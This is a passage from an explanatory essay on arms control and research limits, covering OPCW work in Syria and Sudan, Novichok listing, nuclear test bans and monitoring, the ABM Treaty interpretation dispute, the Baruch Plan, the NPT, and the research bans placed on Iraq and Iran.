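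Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 others might have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. AP (2026) reported in May that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these other sites. In August, Syria destroyed 42 unfilled bombs under OPCW verification, the first destruction of chemical munitions in the country since 2014.

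The new access may not last, because the inspectors are short of money. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned in October 2026 that the organisation might have to cut core activities, including its work in Syria. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* attributes the shortage to late payments by member states, particularly the United States.

### The Novichok poisonings

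In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died from exposure to the poison. Britain holds Russian operatives responsible, but Russia denies involvement.

Novichoks were not on any schedule at the time. Using one to poison people already broke the convention, because the purpose test covers unlisted chemicals. But the Schedule 1 limits did not apply to them, so a state could have made several kilograms for protective research without declaring it as Schedule 1 production.

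The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed extending Schedule 1 in October 2018, as recorded in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*. A year later the parties agreed unanimously to add Novichoks, according to a Canadian government statement quoted in WorldECR's *Canada adds Salisbury attack chemicals to control list* (2020). The changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack, and were the first ever made to the lists of chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). They added three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1. Because whole families are listed, a chemist cannot escape the rules by slightly altering one molecule.

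The OPCW (2020) applied the existing declaration rules to the new entries in its guidance. A university team studying Novichok antidotes can therefore still make less than 100 grams a year without declaring it, while a defence laboratory doing similar work must declare any amount it makes.

The listing gives inspectors a better chance of finding a production site, but it was unlikely to prevent another poisoning. Less than three months after it took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a Novichok-type agent. The British government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero in November 2026, called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. It said that a different poison, epibatidine, had very probably killed Navalny in 2024, and it accused Russian forces of using riot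 control agents in Ukraine.

### Challenge inspections

The convention's drafters expected some states to hide weapons at undeclared sites, so Article IX lets any party request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, can stop one only by a three-quarters vote, so no single government has a veto like the one the Soviet Union had over complaints about biological weapons. The inspected state may use "managed access" to cover papers or equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, which would give some protection to a laboratory with commercial secrets.

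The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) reported that no party had requested a challenge inspection, or the treaty's formal investigation of alleged chemical weapons use, since the treaty took effect in 1997. Governments had instead asked for missions arranged case by case, including in Syria, Britain and Ukraine.

Those missions partly explain the lack of requests, since a government that can get samples analysed by consent has less need for a confrontation. Political risks probably also deter requests. Demanding an inspection may mean revealing secret intelligence about where to look, and a search that finds nothing could clear a guilty state. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018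 instead of launching airstrikes. It would have been lawful and far less dangerous, but inspectors would still have needed Assad's forces to let them reach the right buildings.

The OPCW trains its staff for challenge inspections, but many governments have not made the practical arrangements required of them. By the end of May 2025, 51 parties had not named the airport or other entry point that an inspection team should use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies for inspectors. These gaps could delay inspections that need to happen quickly.

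Sudan is the latest test of the convention. In 2025 the United States determined that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons during the civil war, which the Sudanese authorities deny. *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (The National, 2026) reports that American diplomats told the Executive Council in July 2026 that inspectors must have immediate and unrestricted access. Sudan set up a national committee to investigate, but the Americans rejected it as a substitute for independent inspection.

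In September a team of former OPCW officials published a report based on interviews with eight Sudanese witnesses. The team found credible evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals, but did not identify the chemicals or conclude that anyone had used them as weapons, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). The Washington Post, which published its own investigation that month, noted that proving a weapons programme would require access to sites and physical evidence.

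A challenge inspection is meant to provide that access. By late November, however, member states had asked Sudan only for clarification, and there was no public sign that any had requested an inspection. Dallafior said her staff had still received no detailed information about the allegations, and she urged governments with evidence to share it, in confidence if necessary (The National, *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks*, 2026).

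## Nuclear test bans and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: field tests banned, laboratory work allowed

The nuclear test bans and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty mostly banned things that one country can detect from outside another, such as an explosion that shakes the ground or a weapon on an outdoor test range, and did not restrict indoor work. They relied much less on access than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires inspectors to get into the right buildings, many of which the Syrian government kept closed to them for a decade.

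### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout reached people thousands of kilometres away. In 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country.

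The governments had also spent years discussing a ban on underground tests, but failed to reach one mainly because they could not agree on how to verify it. Other countries can detect an open-air test by collecting its fallout. A well-contained underground test produces little they can detect except tremors, and seismologists in the early 1960s could not reliably tell a small test from an earthquake. The American government wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and by early 1963 was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet government, which feared spying, offered no more than three. Weapons designers in both countries also wanted to continue testing, so neither government had much reason to compromise.

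The treaty significantly reduced radioactive particles in the atmosphere, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But the treaty did little to slow weapons research. Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, puts the total of American tests at 1,030, and more than half of them took place underground after 1963.

### What the 1996 treaty forbids

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its parties agree not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and the ban applies everywhere, including underground. *Article I*, an official American analysis available from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how the negotiators chose these words and what they left out.

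The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not define a nuclear explosion. The United States decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test, which they considered unnecessary, too hard to define and too costly to verify. The United States also opposed this ban because it wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty.

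The United States interprets the treaty as allowing governments to design, develop, produce and modify nuclear weapons, test their parts, and flight-test them without a nuclear explosion. The treaty therefore bans one research method and allows the rest. That method matters because designers have no direct proof that a new weapon works unless they can explode it.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is not in force. It takes effect 180 days after ratification by all of 44 named countries that had nuclear power or research reactors, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. Any one of the 44 can therefore block it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 countries had ratified the treaty by August 2026, but nine of the 44 were missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel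 have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

Governments have nevertheless almost stopped testing. Robert Floyd, head of the treaty's organisation, told the UN General Assembly in August 2026 that there had been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. North Korea conducted the most recent test in September 2017, and in January 2026 the pause became the longest since testing began.

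The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is only partly responsible for the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before there was a treaty to sign. The treaty probably helped turn those temporary decisions into a lasting expectation, since a government that tests now must explain itself to 179 countries that have promised not to.

### How the monitoring network detects an explosion

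The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The network's 170 seismic stations record waves travelling through the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. These movements produce different mixtures of waves, so analysts can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake. They locate the source by comparing when the waves reached different stations.

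Another 11 stations detect sound in the oceans, where it travels very far, and 60 detect low-frequency sound in the air. About 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of them also check for radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test through cracks in the rock. The xenon helps establish that an explosion was nuclear, which tremors alone cannot do. Seismic stations immediately recorded North Korea's first test, a small one in 2006, and a station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks later.

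The network can't detect everything. Floyd has said that its monitors can observe explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). A government might also muffle the tremors from a larger device by setting it off inside a big underground cavity, where the blast presses less hard on the surrounding rock. Specialists call this decoupling.

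The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let its parties send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event, but only once it is in force. Because ratification has been delayed, countries can detect such events with the existing monitoring network but have no right under the treaty to inspect the site.

### Weapons research without explosions

In August 1995, President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions but would continue to study its weapons by other means. The programme, which became known as stockpile stewardship, is meant to keep old weapons safe and reliable without testing them.

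Much of the work is computer modelling, which scientists check against data from past tests. They also run subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium with high explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. These experiments show how the metal behaves under extreme pressure, which matters because the plutonium in stored weapons ages. Other scientists X-ray mock weapons as they implode, with a substitute metal in place of the nuclear material.

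Laser fusion lets scientists study the hottest stage of a thermonuclear weapon on a tiny scale. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat a small target until the hydrogen in it fuses. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and fusion released 3.15 megajoules. It was the first laboratory experiment in which fusion produced more energy than the lasers had delivered. However, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, far more than fusion released.

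The National Ignition Facility would have been unlawful if negotiators had banned every sudden release of nuclear energy rather than only nuclear explosions. The American government relies on its 1975 statement that "explosion" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover tiny laser-heated pellets whose energy is "non-destructively contained within a suitable vessel". That reading is reasonable, since the facility's 2022 experiment released about as much energy as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT, inside a chamber that scientists used again.

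These substitutes are most useful to countries that have already tested a great deal. The United States can check its models against the results of 1,030 tests, while China has the results of 45. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) thought that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. If they are right, the ban restricts research most where governments have the most left to learn. A country without nuclear weapons might call that unfair, but it is a large part of the purpose for anyone trying to limit new kinds of weapon.

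### The loss of peaceful nuclear explosions

The ban on "any other nuclear explosion" also ended the use of nuclear explosions in civil engineering. Between 1961 and 1973 the United States carried out 27 explosions to explore peaceful uses such as digging harbours and releasing natural gas from rock. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120 to create underground storage, map the Earth's crust and dig a reservoir. In 1966 its engineers used one to seal a gas well that had been on fire for almost three years.

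Negotiators had put the same words in the 1963 treaty because any nuclear explosion could have military value, whatever its stated purpose. In 1974 India illustrated their concern by describing its first nuclear test as peaceful. During the talks in the 1990s, China tried to keep the right to peaceful underground explosions but eventually gave up. The resulting treaty allows a future conference to reconsider the question, but every party would have to agree, and any amendment would have to rule out military benefits, though it is hard to see how one could.

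The practical loss was probably small. The American programme had ended two decades earlier because of cost and public opposition, and gas from its test wells was slightly radioactive. But the ban also ended some scientific uses of nuclear explosions. Chemists had discovered einsteinium and fermium in the debris of an American hydrogen bomb test in 1952, and geologists lost a very powerful source of seismic waves. The treaty therefore does not spare research in the strong sense, which requires that no legitimate project be lost.

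The nuclear test ban was designed to apply regardless of purpose, so that a government cannot escape it by claiming a peaceful one. This differs from the biological and chemical weapons conventions, under which a scientist's purpose can make an activity lawful.

### The dispute over renewed testing

In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy tests them all the time without a nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missiles. Lendon reported that on 5 November President Vladimir Putin directed the Russian military to start preparing for its own tests.

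In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said more clearly that the United States was ready to match low-yield tests by China and Russia, but not to return to huge explosions in the atmosphere. He said that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion in China on 22 June 2020, and that an underground cavity had probably muffled it. China called the allegations "outright lies".

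The public evidence is inconclusive. Floyd said his organisation had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test, but an explosion below 500 tonnes could have gone undetected. Tandon also reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no unusual activity in satellite images of China's test site and no conclusive evidence of an explosion. Even if Yeaw is right that it was an explosion, tremors alone would not show that it was nuclear.

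Yeaw argued that a treaty whose monitors miss small tests is "basically a fig leaf". The gap he identified is real, because experienced designers can learn something from a very small test, and the treaty does not define a nuclear test explosion, which leaves room to argue about what counts as one. But a very small test could not show whether a full-size thermonuclear weapon works. Resuming tests in response would also give other governments an excuse to conduct larger tests, from which they could learn much more.

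Better instruments would be a more direct response, and the United States is working on those too. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests (NNSA 2026). Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test that American officials accuse China of conducting.

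The United States had still not said clearly by early October 2026 whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that Russian authorities blamed the United States for the test-ban treaty's failure to enter into force, and that the voluntary halt to testing was also in doubt.

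### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the word "develop"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if one of them defended its whole territory, the other would build more missiles to get through. The treaty let each country defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area.

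The ABM Treaty allowed both countries to develop new fixed land-based defences and test them at agreed ranges. But in Article V, reproduced in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, each party undertakes "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.

Neither country could inspect the other's laboratories. Each had to rely on what the treaty calls national technical means, chiefly satellites and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or conceal things from them. This made a ban on "developing" a space weapon hard to verify, because in ordinary usage "developing" a weapon includes building a prototype indoors, where no satellite can see it.

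Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told senators considering the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 that the ban on development would begin at the point "where field testing is initiated". Earlier work in the laboratory would remain lawful. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* gives the same reading and explains that laboratory work was allowed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could verify what the other did in its laboratories.

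A Soviet radar shows why the drafters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were wise not to restrict laboratory work. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outwards, so that they would be of little use for defending its interior. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. American satellites found it, and in January 1984 the Reagan administration declared it a violation. The Soviet government eventually promised to take it down.

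American officials had trouble judging what was inside a laser building at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan. The Defense Department described the laser as probably able to attack satellites. When the Soviet government let American visitors in during July 1989, they found a 20-kilowatt laser, about a hundredth as powerful as the largest American weapon laser. If the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had banned laser research, the United States might have cited the building's electricity supply and the size of its mirror as evidence that the Soviet Union was cheating.

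### Sofaer's broad interpretation

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would protect the whole country from nuclear missiles. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, included research on lasers and particle beams that might shoot down missiles from orbit. Scientists could do the early work in laboratories, but they would have to test such a weapon in space to find out whether it worked there, and Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty appeared to forbid that.

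On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty allowed such tests. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had reached this conclusion after two and a half weeks of study. Under his broad interpretation, the ban on developing and testing mobile systems covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972.

Sofaer's argument began with Article II, which defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. He thought the definition could be read to cover only those three components. Under that reading, a laser in orbit would not be an "ABM system", and Article V would not apply to it.

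Sofaer found support in Agreed Statement D, which the two countries attached to the treaty. It provides that if systems "based on other physical principles" are created in the future, the two governments will discuss specific limits on them. Sofaer argued that this provision would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered future technology. The two governments also seemed to accept that somebody might create such systems, which would be odd if they had forbidden developing them.

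Sofaer's last argument was that the secret negotiating record showed the Soviets had never agreed to American proposals to ban the development and testing of such devices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, Senator Pete Wilson, who had spent six hours reading the record, said that the American negotiators had failed to get the Soviets to accept the narrow reading and then told the Senate that they had succeeded.

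### Nunn's rebuttal

Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published a series of studies in 1987 that rejected Sofaer's conclusions. He examined what the negotiators had understood, what the Nixon administration had told the Senate, and how both countries had treated the treaty since. The Los Angeles Times' *ABM Treaty Mischief Earns Reaganites Another Rap* reports that he rejected the State Department's position on all three.

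The treaty's wording counts against Sofaer's reading. The word "currently" in Article II suggests that the three components are examples of what a system contained in 1972. The State Department (1972) read it that way when it sent the treaty to President Nixon, explaining that the article defines a system "in terms of its function". Its letter discussed future technology only in connection with deployment and never mentioned lasers in space. But if the definition depends on function, a laser built to destroy missiles is an ABM system, and Article V forbids developing one for use in space.

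Agreed Statement D fits this reading too. Its stated aim is to ensure fulfilment of Article III, which concerns deployment at the permitted sites on land. A country could lawfully develop a fixed laser on the ground, because on land Article V restricts only mobile systems. The statement barred the country from installing that laser at a permitted site without a new agreement, so it was not redundant even if Article V already covered lasers in orbit. It also calls the future devices "ABM systems", a term that Sofaer said did not include them.

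Sofaer conceded that his review of the Senate's record had been "incomplete", and Nunn acknowledged that the negotiating record contained "some ambiguities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*. Eight members of the American negotiating team signed a letter in March 1987 supporting the traditional reading. Paul Nitze, the only senior negotiator still in government, sided with the administration.

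The evidence supports Nunn. Treaties are usually interpreted first by their text and then by the parties' later conduct. Negotiating records, the source of Sofaer's best evidence, matter mainly if those leave the meaning unclear. The text favours the traditional reading, and both governments had followed it for 13 years. Even if Wilson was right about what the Soviet negotiators refused in 1972, their government was insisting by 1985 that the ban applied to both countries, so the United States could hardly claim that the Soviet Union had never accepted it.

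The traditional reading also prevailed in practice. The administration defended the broad interpretation but did not act on it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty* noted. In late 1987 Congress barred spending on tests beyond the traditional limits, and renewed the restriction in the following years. Research continued on a large scale within those limits, and the programme spent more than $700 million on lasers alone in the 1990 fiscal year.

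### A physical event and a contested word

Sofaer and Nunn disagreed mainly about which devices the treaty covered. The Soviet and American governments also disagreed about how much work on those devices should be lawful. In March 1985 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on space weapons that included research, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology. It later accepted research but wanted to confine it to laboratories. Nazarkin (2024), a former Soviet negotiator, names missile defence as the main reason two summits between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed.

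Confining work to laboratories would have raised the same difficulty, because the two countries would have had to define a laboratory. A sealed chamber in Nevada would clearly qualify, but an instrument on a space station might not. To get around this, Gorbachev proposed in April 1987 that experts from both countries agree on a list of devices that neither would put into space. The list could have limited, for example, the power of a laser or the size of its mirror. The United States remained officially committed to the broad interpretation, and the two countries did not agree on a list.

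The test bans have caused fewer arguments of this kind because an explosion is a physical event. People can dispute whether a release of energy equal to a few kilograms of TNT is a nuclear explosion, but nobody can argue that a 10,000-tonne blast was research. The meanings of "develop" and "component" are open to dispute even for the largest projects, because a government can describe an expensive weapon in orbit as an experiment, or as one part of a system that doesn't yet exist.

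In one of Reagan's projects, scientists hoped to build an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the ABM Treaty allowed its development. But a ban on all nuclear explosions would have stopped both the United States and the Soviet Union from completing such a laser, since firing it required setting off the bomb.

The test ban achieves its relative clarity by forbidding harmless explosions as well as dangerous ones. It also relies on the chance fact that nuclear weapons need a test that shakes the ground. Designers of other dangerous technologies may be able to learn everything they need without doing anything visible from outside.

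### The American withdrawal

In the 1990s the argument moved to defences against shorter-range missiles. The treaty allowed such defences but did not precisely distinguish them from the ones it restricted, as the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed that test targets could fly no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. Many members of Congress opposed the agreements, which never entered into force.

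By then, opponents of the treaty had a list of work that they said it prevented. The list in *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, included tests of a ship-based interceptor against faster and longer-range targets and tests of interceptors on mobile launchers. These were application projects more than basic research, but engineers had to test the systems outdoors to learn whether they worked.

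President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, using a "supreme interests" clause like the one in the Pelindaba Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. It would have been necessary even under Sofaer's interpretation, because the ship-based and mobile defences that critics wanted to test used interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The 1972 definition named these three components, so the treaty forbade those tests on either reading.

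## Nuclear energy and Iran: when peaceful research also leads towards a weapon

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for a weapon, and the same machines can do both. The other main bomb material, plutonium, forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, even in a reactor built to make isotopes for hospitals. Engineers can extract the plutonium by a chemical process called reprocessing. A country that studies these techniques for peaceful reasons also learns how to make the material for a bomb. Designing the bomb itself is a separate subject with few peaceful uses.

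### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the American secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose international controls on atomic energy. Consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, worked out the details. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had the most influence on the result, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

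*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by the Atomic Archive, argued that inspectors could not keep the world safe if nations ran their own dangerous nuclear plants. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run those plants and leave everything else to nations. The report considered an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of three problems: obtaining the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and making them into weapons. Dangerous activities therefore included uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production, and research and development on atomic explosives.

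The safe list included radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors too weak to make much plutonium, and, under some supervision, power reactors that used "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with isotopes that make it harder to explode. Denaturing works well for uranium, but the consultants were too optimistic about plutonium, because a skilled designer can build a weapon with the plutonium from an ordinary power reactor. They did warn that the line between safe and dangerous would move as knowledge advanced.

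That was one reason for giving the authority a research role. It would study atomic explosives itself, so it would be the first to know if another material turned out to be dangerous. It would also encourage research in universities and companies, and its scientists would visit those laboratories as both colleagues and inspectors.

Under the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report's plan, inspectors would not have had to judge anyone's purpose, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal" (Atomic Archive copy). Only an international authority could mine uranium. Anyone else who opened a mine would break the rules, whatever the uranium was for. The Biological Weapons Convention later took the opposite approach, making legality depend on purpose. The 1946 plan would have been easier to check, but governments would have had to hand over a whole industry to the authority. The report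 estimated that about half of all nuclear power would have to come from the authority's own plants.

### The Baruch Plan and why it failed

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946, Atomic Archive) kept the proposed international authority and would have given it the "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives. Nations would have been able to do other atomic research under "reasonable licensing arrangements".

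Baruch's main change was to call for swift and certain penalties for violations, with no country able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2005) notes that his automatic punishments went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

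Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing bombs first. The Soviet government also insisted on keeping its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could block, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it "a dead letter by early 1947".

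A different order of steps or a softer rule on the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, points out that in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Stalin did approve a proposal for international inspection in November 1946, but under the Security Council.

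The research monopoly would also have affected the two countries differently, because Soviet scientists would have had to stop trying to find out how to build a bomb, which American scientists already knew. Baruch offered to share the American knowledge in stages, but only after the treaty was in force, so the Soviet government would have had to trust its main rival to keep that promise.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

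The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, left nuclear industries under national control. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Article III requires them to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

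Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention research. William Foster, who led the American disarmament agency, told senators in 1968 that building a prototype bomb would break the treaty, but that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not. He did not say exactly where between the two the ban began. A party could therefore argue that bomb-design calculations were lawful as long as it did not intend to build anything.

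Safeguards largely don't address this question because they track nuclear material rather than knowledge. A plant's operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors verify these accounts by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. The agency designs its checks to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

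Since 1997 many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It requires governments to declare some research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the work uses no nuclear material. However, it exempts theoretical and basic research, and it does not cover most work on the weapon itself, such as shaping explosives.

### India's 1974 test

India's first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor near Mumbai. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both on condition that India use them for peaceful purposes. Indian scientists used the reactor to train, make isotopes and carry out ordinary physics experiments. It could also make roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and India had built its own plant to extract it. India described the explosion as peaceful and denied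 breaking its promise.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have classed India's CIRUS reactor as dangerous because of how much plutonium it could make. Canada and the United States had relied on India's stated peaceful purpose. India's 1974 nuclear test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India had not joined it. Article II already barred members without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive, including a "peaceful" one. But the treaty lets members run a reactor like CIRUS under safeguards, and Article X lets them leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

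Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate controls on sales. The promise of peaceful use had not prevented a bomb, and the restrictions that followed made civilian research harder, because Indian researchers lost access to much foreign nuclear equipment and fuel until the group relaxed its rules for India in 2008.

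### The ban on nuclear research in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards, but in the 1980s it secretly worked on enrichment and bomb design at sites that inspectors did not visit. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, material usable in them, or "any research, development, support or manufacturing facilities" related to them. The ceasefire took effect only when Iraq accepted, and the ban on its exports would end only when it had complied.

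Inspectors soon caught Iraq hiding equipment. In August 1991 the Council responded with Resolution 707, ordering Iraq to stop all nuclear activities except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry. *UN Security Council resolutions 687, 707 and 715 and their implications* (Gsponer, Hurni and Klement, 1997) reproduces the list that defined the two bans. Resolution 687 prohibited research on enrichment, reprocessing and making nuclear explosives. Resolution 707 added fusion experiments, particle accelerators and research on the physics of radiation, unless it served one of the permitted uses.

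This restriction applied to research whatever its purpose. An Iraqi physicist could use a radioactive isotope to treat a tumour but could not build an accelerator to study atomic nuclei. Gsponer and colleagues considered it a valuable precedent because accelerators and fusion devices can help to make bomb material. They wanted treaties to restrict research in all relevant areas, "whether they are claimed to be for military or civilian purpose". If applied worldwide, their proposal would have threatened much of modern physics in order to block methods that no country is known to have used as its main source of bomb material.

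IAEA inspectors, who had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, destroyed or removed the parts of its nuclear weapons programme that they found. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in late 2002. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

The restriction had therefore largely held, but Iraq could not convince the American and British governments of that, and they used its supposed weapons programmes to justify the invasion. Nobody could rule out that hidden research remained. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on centrifuges for enriching uranium, kept documents and parts buried in his garden until he handed them over in 2003.

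The restrictions outlasted Saddam Hussein's government by seven years. According to the United Nations, the Security Council ended them in December 2010 with *Resolution 1957* (2010), citing Iraq's support for international rules against the spread of weapons. By then, most nuclear research in Iraq had been unlawful for more than nineteen years, including research unrelated to weapons.

### Research limits in the Iran agreement

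The 2015 agreement with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, restricted research much more precisely. Iran negotiated it with the five nuclear-weapon states, Germany and the European Union, and accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. A Joint Commission of the parties supervised the agreement.

Iran enriches uranium with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The European External Action Service's *Annex I* limited Iran to running 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, and to enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. Newer models enrich much faster, so a country that has perfected them can make bomb material sooner and in a smaller, more easily hidden plant. The annex therefore also limited how Iran could study them.

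| Research | What Iran could do | Duration of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of advanced centrifuges with uranium | Test four models (IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8), only at a pilot plant at Natanz | 10 years for the models, 15 for the site |
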